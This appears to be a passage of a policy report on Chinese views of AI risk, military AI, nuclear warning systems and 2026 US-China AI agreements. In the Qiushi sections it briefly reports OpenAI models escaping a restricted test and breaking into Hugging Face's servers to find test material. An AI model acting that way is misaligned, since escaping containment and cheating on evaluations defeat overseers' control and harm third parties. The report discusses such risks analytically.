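Whether Beijing would sabotage an American AI project, negotiate over it or try to overtake it depends on what China's leaders believe about AI. In public, Chinese officials accept that AI could escape human control and that a machine's mistake could escalate a conflict, but they seldom put either danger first. Most of their warnings are about people who might use AI against China, and none of their leading statements in 2026 proposes slowing AI down.

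### Whose words count most?

A speech by Xi Jinping carries more authority than any other Chinese source, because other officials have to study and apply it. Articles that ministers sign with their own names rank second, followed by the Communist Party's journals, then the armed forces' newspaper and military scholars, and finally academics at civilian universities. The most authoritative texts are usually the least specific. Xi states principles that would fit many policies, and the scholars who discuss missiles and algorithms speak mainly for themselves.

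On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He then asked all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, the phrase Chinese officials usually use for American restrictions on technology. On 24 September, before talks with Donald Trump at the White House, Xi said both countries should ensure human control over AI development. This remark comes from a Russian paraphrase in Life.ru's *Си Цзиньпин* (2026), so the exact wording is uncertain.

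Xi has not explained what human control would require of a military commander. *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (强化风险意识 确保安全可控) is a Xinhua commentary that the Chinese military's news site republished (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It lists laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and repeats Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In this comparison, control allows AI to develop quickly.

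It is also unclear which humans Xi has in mind. Puel argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. If so, a chatbot that helped users criticise the Party at their request might count as out of control, although an American safety researcher would call it obedient.

Chinese diplomats come closer to discussing nuclear risk. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, spoke about miscalculation and strategic stability. The term "strategic stability" connects AI to an old dispute, because Beijing has long complained that American missile defences undermine it.

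### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article about AI on 13 September in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战, 2026), on the financial site JRJ, reproduces his list of six major risks in Chinese.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Main source of the danger |
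|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, American models that find software flaws | Countries and groups with the best models |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign data-mining; Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Foreign spies and careless citizens |
| Monopoly | Blacklists of companies and controls on technology | Countries that lead in AI |
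| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | AI in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel | Whoever has the better algorithms |

The technology itself is the main source of danger in only one row of the table. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen does not mention human extinction. That may reflect his job as much as the government's beliefs, because an intelligence minister is supposed to look for enemies. Chen's article also appeared only one day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so he had probably finished it too early to respond. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that others in Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to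 hold China back.

The last risk on Chen's list is the most relevant to war. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to see in finer detail, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He adds that AI went from a supporting role to a key one in the Iran war. His point works equally well as an argument for building military AI, and it closely resembles Admiral Correll's case for harnessing the technology first.

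The English version is milder. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) leaves out the Iran war and the names of the American models, and reports Chen as saying only that algorithms could influence the outcome of battles. The softening may not be deliberate, since a newspaper has to shorten a long article, but a foreign reader who relied on this version would miss how similar Chen's language is to an American admiral's.

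### A warning about human survival

The strongest Chinese warning about loss of control appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

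Just before this, Qing Yuan describes something close to AI-assisted war, in which armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons faster, command systems leave less time for decisions, and an algorithm's misjudgement could easily make a conflict escalate. Qing Yuan adds that existing international law does not settle who would be guilty of the resulting war crimes. The essay covers two of the three scenarios that American speakers warn about. It leaves out the third, a war over the AI race, as do Xi's July speech and Chen's list.

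Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Jacques Thibodeau reports this judgement in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) with two cautions: readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

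Sheehan is probably right about the novelty, since an editor at a Party journal would not casually print a sentence about human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战, 2026), so the editors did not treat it as a slip. But "Qing Yuan" is probably a pen name, and no leader has made the claim under their own name. The meaning of the key term, *zhineng baofa*, is also slightly uncertain, as Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The reference to AI developing its own goals makes the stronger reading more likely.

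Qing Yuan's remedies are much weaker than the warning. Because rival governments cannot agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Difficult negotiations often begin this way, but it is a strange response to a threat to human survival that might arrive within a few years. Qing Yuan either thinks the threat is distant or had no authority to propose anything bolder.

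Chinese commentators also use loss of control as evidence against the United States. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for material about the test. On *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？), compares them to an exam candidate who searches the drawers in the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong calls loss of control a real risk and criticises America's market-led approach for putting too little emphasis on safety.

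That criticism has some merit, but the break-in is poor evidence that China's approach is safer. American companies had the most capable models, which were the most likely to carry out such a break-in, and OpenAI disclosed the incident. A Chinese company that did not disclose a similar incident would look safer than it was.

### What is intelligentised warfare?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave them tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects these through sensors and networks, so that a radar on one ship can guide a missile from another. Intelligentisation adds AI that interprets what the sensors detect, proposes a plan and coordinates the weapons, including drones that can keep operating without a pilot. The stages overlap, and the PLA is still working on the second.

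Xi called for faster military intelligentisation at the Party congress in 2017, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". By October 2026 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, was treating the change as unavoidable. Although the government promises to keep people in control, the newspaper's *Grasping the Momentum of Military Intelligentisation* (把握军事智能化发展时与势, 2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies use a new technology, it forces them to fight differently, often against their commanders' will.

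Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* describes PLA writers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds and people to have to hand much of the command to machines. The PLA has a particular reason to find this attractive, because its own media have complained since about 2015 of officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. Software that drafted plans could make up for some of these weaknesses, but these officers would also be the least able to tell when its advice was wrong.

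The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which wants to keep important decisions for itself. A machine that launched an attack on its own would violate the Party's command over the armed forces more completely than a disobedient general would. This makes an automatic nuclear system less likely in China, though software could still shape the information its leaders see.

Xie Siqiang of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warns in *Promote AI for Good, Build a Shared Security Barrier* (推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障, 2026) that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that out-of-control autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. Xie published the article in the armed forces' newspaper for an international security forum in Beijing, so the intended audience included foreigners. Articles for domestic readers are better evidence of what specialists think. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University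 reviewed 59 of them for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many doubts about data, the reliability of AI and its effect on escalation.

The way the PLA plans to fight could cause inadvertent escalation. The Pentagon describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the systems that hold an enemy's forces together, and the PLA then strikes them. American targets would include satellites and communication networks, some of which also serve nuclear forces. American officers who suddenly lost an early-warning satellite could draw the same frightening conclusion as the Chinese officers who lost their radar in the earlier example.

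Chinese strategists may underestimate the risk that a conventional war with the United States would become nuclear. *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, draws on Chinese writings and interviews with Chinese experts. The experts doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, but were fairly confident that a conventional war would not become nuclear. A planner with those beliefs would be very careful with AI in a launch system and much less careful with AI that chooses satellites to disable.

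### A smaller force and the fear of missing an attack

China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, according to the Pentagon, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders plan to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Better American sensors therefore worry Chinese strategists more than they would worry Russian ones, even if hidden missiles remain hard to find.

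A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or by missing a real one (a false negative). American discussions of AI focus on false positives. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argued in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese strategists worry more about missing a real attack. This difference could affect how each country designs its software, because a detector that misses fewer attacks usually raises more false alarms.

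A simple calculation shows why a vulnerable country might accept those alarms. Let *F* be the harm from retaliating against an attack that never happened, and *M* the harm from failing to fire before a real attack lands. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, firing at once looks better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A country with secure submarines can retaliate later, so its *M* is small. If *F* is 99 times *M*, its leaders should wait unless they are more than 99% sure that an attack is real. If a country would lose its whole force by waiting, and its leaders think this as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, the threshold falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, and a humane leader might never fire on warning. But by this reasoning, China's nuclear build-up, which alarms Washington, could give Beijing more reason to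 wait if the new weapons can survive an attack.

The build-up also includes equipment for firing quickly. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so no alarm could have led to an immediate launch. It has since put missiles into some of its new silos, and the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. Launching on warning is compatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning is correct. If China launched on a false warning, it would start a nuclear war while believing it had kept that promise.

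None of this proves that AI has entered Chinese nuclear command, because fast satellites can work with ordinary software. The clearest route for AI into nuclear forces is indirect, through the PLA Rocket Force, which operates both conventional and nuclear missiles. Its DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. If the force bought targeting or planning software for conventional missiles, units with nuclear duties would already have it, even if nobody had decided to automate nuclear war.

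### Does American containment drive the race?

Beijing's account of the race begins with American restrictions. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of treating AI as a weapon, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive groups outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that these actions destroy trust and block cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

The dates don't support the claim that American restrictions started the race. Xi's call for military intelligentisation and the government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 both date from 2017, before Washington imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Beijing has a better case that restrictions can worsen an existing race. Chen responds to them by calling for more research on chips and basic software, and Chinese officials who read Amodei's plan can see that a slowdown "limited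 by the lead" assumes that China stays behind. But lifting the controls would not necessarily slow China down, because Chinese companies would have more computing power and the PLA would still want the initiative on the battlefield.

Chinese officials also say that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Chen says that China will "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers". American chip controls mostly do not depend on how safely a company behaves. They apply to China as a country, so Beijing is right to see them as part of a strategic rivalry. American officials rarely deny this. They defend the controls mainly as a way to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, and Chen's own remarks about algorithms and battlefield initiative make their concern about military use look reasonable.

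Beijing does not apply its principle to itself either. In April 2025 China cited national security when it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals that other countries' industries need. Chen's article lists six ways in which AI threatens China's security, including citizens' use of foreign AI products. Some of these threats are real, as are some that the United States cites, but China defines its own security so broadly that it is not well placed to accuse the United States of overstretching the concept.

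The argument for the United Nations is more appealing. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in AI. If those countries wrote the rules alone, most governments would have no say. A UN role would also benefit Beijing, which has a veto in the Security Council and many allies in the General Assembly. It can present itself as the champion of countries without AI, even though Chinese companies have produced nearly 1,000 large language models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's count. China has also sponsored a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, founded in Shanghai in 2026. Beijing can influence this body more easily than the UN, though the organisation's supporters would say that any country can join, unlike the American clubs.

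China has done less at the UN to restrict autonomous weapons than its speeches suggest. In a 2018 paper for talks on these weapons, Chinese diplomats defined them by five features: they are lethal, they operate with no human involvement, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by themselves beyond human expectations. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would fall outside this definition if its operators could still switch it off. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little. China abstained when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

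The clearest Chinese commitment on AI and nuclear weapons came outside the UN, in Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control.

### Have the warnings changed Chinese policy?

Chinese officials' concerns about AI have had some effect on civilian AI. Wei and colleagues mention an amended cybersecurity law that now covers AI, rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and new ethical standards. China has also published a third version of its AI safety framework, which warns that AI development may start to accelerate itself, according to a summary of Thorbecke's column. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of the same risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. Beijing's concern about losing control of AI therefore predates the *Qiushi* essay and is not only a response to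 American headlines.

There is little sign that Beijing's warnings have slowed AI development in China. Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thibodeau writes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both companies are openly working towards recursive self-improvement, which Qing Yuan describes as a possible threat to human survival, and the Party has not publicly told them to stop.

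The Chinese armed forces are also trying to buy AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that a state-owned arms maker had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself. Researchers in Xi'an said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Procurement notices show only an intention to buy, and the researchers were praising their own work. But they were promoting the same speed that Qing Yuan and Xie present as a danger. Chinese officials, like American ones, promise human control while hurrying to adopt the software.

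Outsiders can check American promises more easily than Chinese ones. The United States has published some of its rules, Congress has debated others, and four people told CNN about the Chinese ship. If a PLA analyst's chatbot had misidentified an American ship that spring, no Chinese newspaper would have reported it and no legislator would have demanded an inquiry. So the lack of known Chinese mistakes is very weak evidence that the PLA is more careful.

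Outsiders cannot tell from public sources whether AI helps to process Chinese missile warnings, what tests the PLA requires before using a model, or whether Xi has issued a secret order that precisely defines "human control". A public rule stating which nuclear tasks the PLA will keep free of AI would be better evidence of a change in policy than another essay about human survival, but publishing it would also reveal something to the United States about how China's nuclear forces work.

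## What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says that in November 2026 they ruled out letting AI act by itself in major military actions, but Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this. Neither government has agreed to limit its weapons or its military software.

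### The nuclear promise of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. The same month Paul Dean, then a State Department official, called on China and Russia to match the promise Britain, France and the United States had already made to keep nuclear weapons under human control. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping met President Biden in Lima. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account uses essentially the same words.

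Biden and Xi's promise is narrower than the Western one of 2022, which also covered actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. Under their wording, software could detect incoming missiles, judge that they were real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

Biden and Xi gave up very little by making this promise, since neither wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without his approval. The promise is therefore easy to believe, but it probably changed little. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, called it an important point of convergence in February 2026, even though both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems.

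### The Washington summit

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's account of the talks explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But a few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

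Those talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade negotiations are an odd place to discuss missiles, since Bessent's department deals with taxes, debt and sanctions and has no nuclear forces. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, but the commerce ministry announced the first session. Trade officials can pass on a promise their presidents have made, but they can hardly work out what it means for an early-warning centre.

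Xi then met Trump in Washington on 24 and 25 September. According to the official Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi asked both sides to "maintain human control over AI technologies" and to stop "guarding against each other". Afterwards each government published its own list of results, the United States in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China in a foreign ministry statement.

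The two lists largely agree, and both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also mentions a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum had not yet been signed at that point, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

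The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label, but Xinhua went on calling it artificial intelligence. The difference could matter in a military agreement. If Washington promised never to let "super intelligence" start a battle, it would mean AI of every kind, but a Chinese officer might take the term in its usual sense and conclude that the promise covered only systems nobody has built yet.

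News reports largely agreed on the facts of the summit but gave very different impressions of it. The White House called the visit historic. An Associated Press article published by ABC News found "no major breakthroughs" but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* (Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom, 2026) also reported no big breakthroughs, but it was discussing economic relations. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) asked about catastrophe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University answered that both countries want to avoid one but won't take "aggressive action together" because they value AI too much as a means of competing.

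Each report therefore compared the summit with something different. A plan for a phone line is almost nothing compared with a treaty, but it is real progress compared with August 2022, when China cancelled several military dialogues after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The channel also didn't exist yet in September, so counting it as an achievement meant trusting the two governments to build it.

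### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and would cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

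It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company. If the company had been Chinese, Washington would have had good reason to call Beijing, which might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. The false report about the Chinese ship is a harder case, because Washington would have had to tell Beijing that American forces had almost boarded the ship by mistake. Governments will be most tempted to hide incidents involving their own armed forces, which are the ones the other side most needs to hear about.

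Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the main sentence, which contains two different promises. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", and SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent then said the agreement meant that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

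These promises differ widely. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would prevent warships from firing automatically at incoming missiles, which some have been able to do for decades. A rule about launching major operations would change almost nothing that armed forces do today, because governments already make those decisions themselves. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have weighed each word, but no joint text exists to show which version the leaders meant.

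The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, as quoted by Faisal, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but did not mention military action. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, and Chinese officials do not appear to have contradicted Bessent. But Xi had been using almost the same words about human control since July, so his statement is poor evidence of a new agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by the end of November.

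It is also unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But the public accounts describe a conversation between leaders, not a session in which specialists compared tests or agreed on what should trigger an alert.

Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". A bilateral deal is compatible with his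 opposition to global regulation, since it gives other countries no say, but it is harder to reconcile with Beijing's argument that the United Nations should write the rules.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States also signed a declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. China signed up to it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

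China has long refused to join formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but Trump said it had now agreed to three-way talks for the first time. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders set no date for the talks and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. Vladimir Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

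### What the promises leave out

Suppose that both governments keep every promise, including the one that only Bessent has described. This is how much of the danger the promises would cover:

| Use of AI | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch | Requires human control | Requires human involvement |
| Detecting an attack and judging whether it is real | Not covered | Not covered |
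| Recommending a strike | Not covered | Allowed if a person takes part in the decision |
| Choosing targets once a person has started an operation | Not covered | Unclear |
| Disabling an enemy's computer network | Not covered | Covered only if the action is "major" |
| Checking that the other side complies | No provision | No provision |

The incident with the Chinese ship would not have broken either promise, because people made every decision.

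"Major" is hard to define because the two sides may judge an action by different standards. An American commander might consider it minor to let software disable one Chinese radar for an hour. Chinese officers would disagree if the radar also watched for nuclear missiles. A useful definition would have to list the targets on which any attack is major, however little damage it does, such as early-warning satellites and nuclear command networks.

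The word "involved" is no easier to define, because it covers both an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute and one who spends an hour on each.

Verification may be the hardest problem. New START let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year, but human control depends on software and on how people use it. A technician could remove the step requiring an officer's approval hours after an inspector had watched it work. Neither government would let the other examine the software closely enough to confirm human control, because that would also reveal how to attack the system.

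Cheating is less of a problem for nuclear launches, because a government that secretly automated the decision would mainly endanger itself. It is a much bigger problem for drones and cyberattacks, where a country that cheated might win a battle because its machines did not have to wait for human approval. The promises that would restrain the armed forces most therefore also need the most checking.

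Kimball wants military officials in every nuclear-armed state to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A foreign government could not rely on these reports, because officials could leave things out. The reports would still be useful at home, because a military needs to know where it uses AI to keep any promise about it.

### Red lines and a hotline

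Two weeks before the Washington summit, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published more detailed proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). American specialist Melanie Sisson, who works at Brookings, wrote it with Chinese specialist Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne describes the proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

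Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or on its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack. Jiang wants red lines that forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and that protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to set up a military hotline for AI incidents and to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

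These ideas fill several gaps in the official promises by covering cyber operations and naming the targets that matter most. But the red lines would still allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command systems, which would frighten the victim just as much. They could also make an accident more dangerous, because if Chinese officers believed that American software could never attack their command network without an order, they would take any attack as deliberate. Both countries would therefore need the hotline as well as the red lines, so that the one whose software had gone wrong could explain quickly.

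A shared definition would be valuable, but the two governments may prefer not to have one. The Pentagon has for years used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, and China has defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. A definition that set a minimum time for review, for instance, would force both governments to say which of their systems don't meet that minimum.

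Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would work. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, Chinese officials refused to take calls from American counterparts. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That could be too slow for an exchange between computer programs, which might be over in minutes.

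One possible reply is that the balloon was a bad test, because Washington had just shot it down and wanted to discuss something that embarrassed Beijing. If Chinese software went wrong, Beijing would be the one with a reason to call. China can also send a message when it has had time to prepare. In September 2024, it told the United States that it was about to test a long-range missile over the Pacific. But announcing a planned test is much easier than admitting an accident, and Chinese officials had time to get permission.

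A better reply is to agree on the messages beforehand. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Officers did not have to decide during a crisis whether to report such an event. Washington and Beijing could similarly list the AI incidents that require a message, and let a duty officer send a standard text without waiting for the leadership. Xi would have to give that permission in advance, which would be difficult in a system as centralised as China's.

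The details matter because an unreliable hotline could be worse than none. Suppose that Chinese software disables an American satellite, and American officers think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Beijing to send a message within an hour saying it was an accident after 90% of accidents and, falsely, after 30% of attacks. (These numbers are invented.) If a message comes, the chance of an accident rises to 75%. If none comes, the chance of an attack rises to about 88%. But if Chinese officials can never get permission to send a message within an hour, the lack of one is not evidence of an attack, and the chance is still 50%. Officers who trusted the hotline would be far too sure that they were under attack.

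Both sides could reduce this risk by testing the channel often. If nobody answered a test call during a quiet week, the Americans would learn not to infer much from silence, and the Chinese might find out which permission was missing.

### Votes at the United Nations

Other countries have tried to get the nuclear powers to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Nearly 120 countries voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained.

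Governments that had promised human control opposed a resolution in favour of it, most likely because the resolution covered the whole command system and not only the decision to launch. American officials want AI to sort warning data and draft plans, so they had little reason to support a text that treated such uses mainly as a danger. China's abstention fits its usual preference for endorsing a principle without inviting others to examine its own forces. A General Assembly resolution is not binding, so voting in favour would have had little practical effect, and the fact that these governments still declined to do so suggests that they want to keep their options open.

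In Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons over the next two years but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### Has fear limited any weapons?

Washington and Beijing have so far responded to their shared fear of AI with statements and plans for communication channels, but no limits on forces. No agreement between them requires either to remove a warhead, slow down a launch procedure or keep AI out of a particular warning system. Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote Kimball's response to the Shenzhen declaration: "We need much more than rhetoric." The firmest restriction between the two countries is the American one on selling advanced chips to China, which the Biden administration imposed unilaterally in October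 2022. Trump has since allowed some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 chip.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, which China has not done, and each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, which nobody can do with AI models. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so a new dialogue could easily stop too.

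Limits on forces might be easier to agree than limits on software. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Storing some warheads apart from their missiles, as China used to, would guard against a false warning, whether it came from a chatbot, a sensor or an officer. Inspectors could also check stored warheads far more easily than a computer program. But China has been moving away from this practice, and a country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack will not want to keep them in storage.

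A smaller step would be to publish what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. One sentence on military AI, issued by both governments in English and Chinese, would settle whether Xi accepted the limit Bessent described, and which version of it.

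## Do doomsday warnings speed up the arms race or slow it down?

Doomsday warnings can speed up the arms race or slow it down, depending on the danger they describe. A warning that AI could escape everyone's control gives both governments a reason to hold back, while a warning that China is about to win gives Washington a reason to hurry and Beijing a reason to hurry in response. The evidence that either kind of warning has changed policy is weaker than many writers suggest, though it is somewhat stronger for warnings about a rival.

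A decision that follows a warning may have other causes. American AI companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, and both countries' armed forces would want better software even if nobody had warned of extinction. Nobody can directly observe how much the warnings speed up or slow down the race, so the evidence has to come from models, surveys, history and the reasons that officials give.

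### A game with two countries

To simplify, suppose that the United States and China each choose once between holding back and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one country, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, or 2 for leaders who fear losing control | 1 |

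If racing alone is worth 4, each country is always better off racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose that leaders come to fear losing control of their own AI, so that racing alone is worth only 2. The race is then a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. With *q* again as the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 50%, so fear makes restraint possible, but each country still needs some trust in the other.

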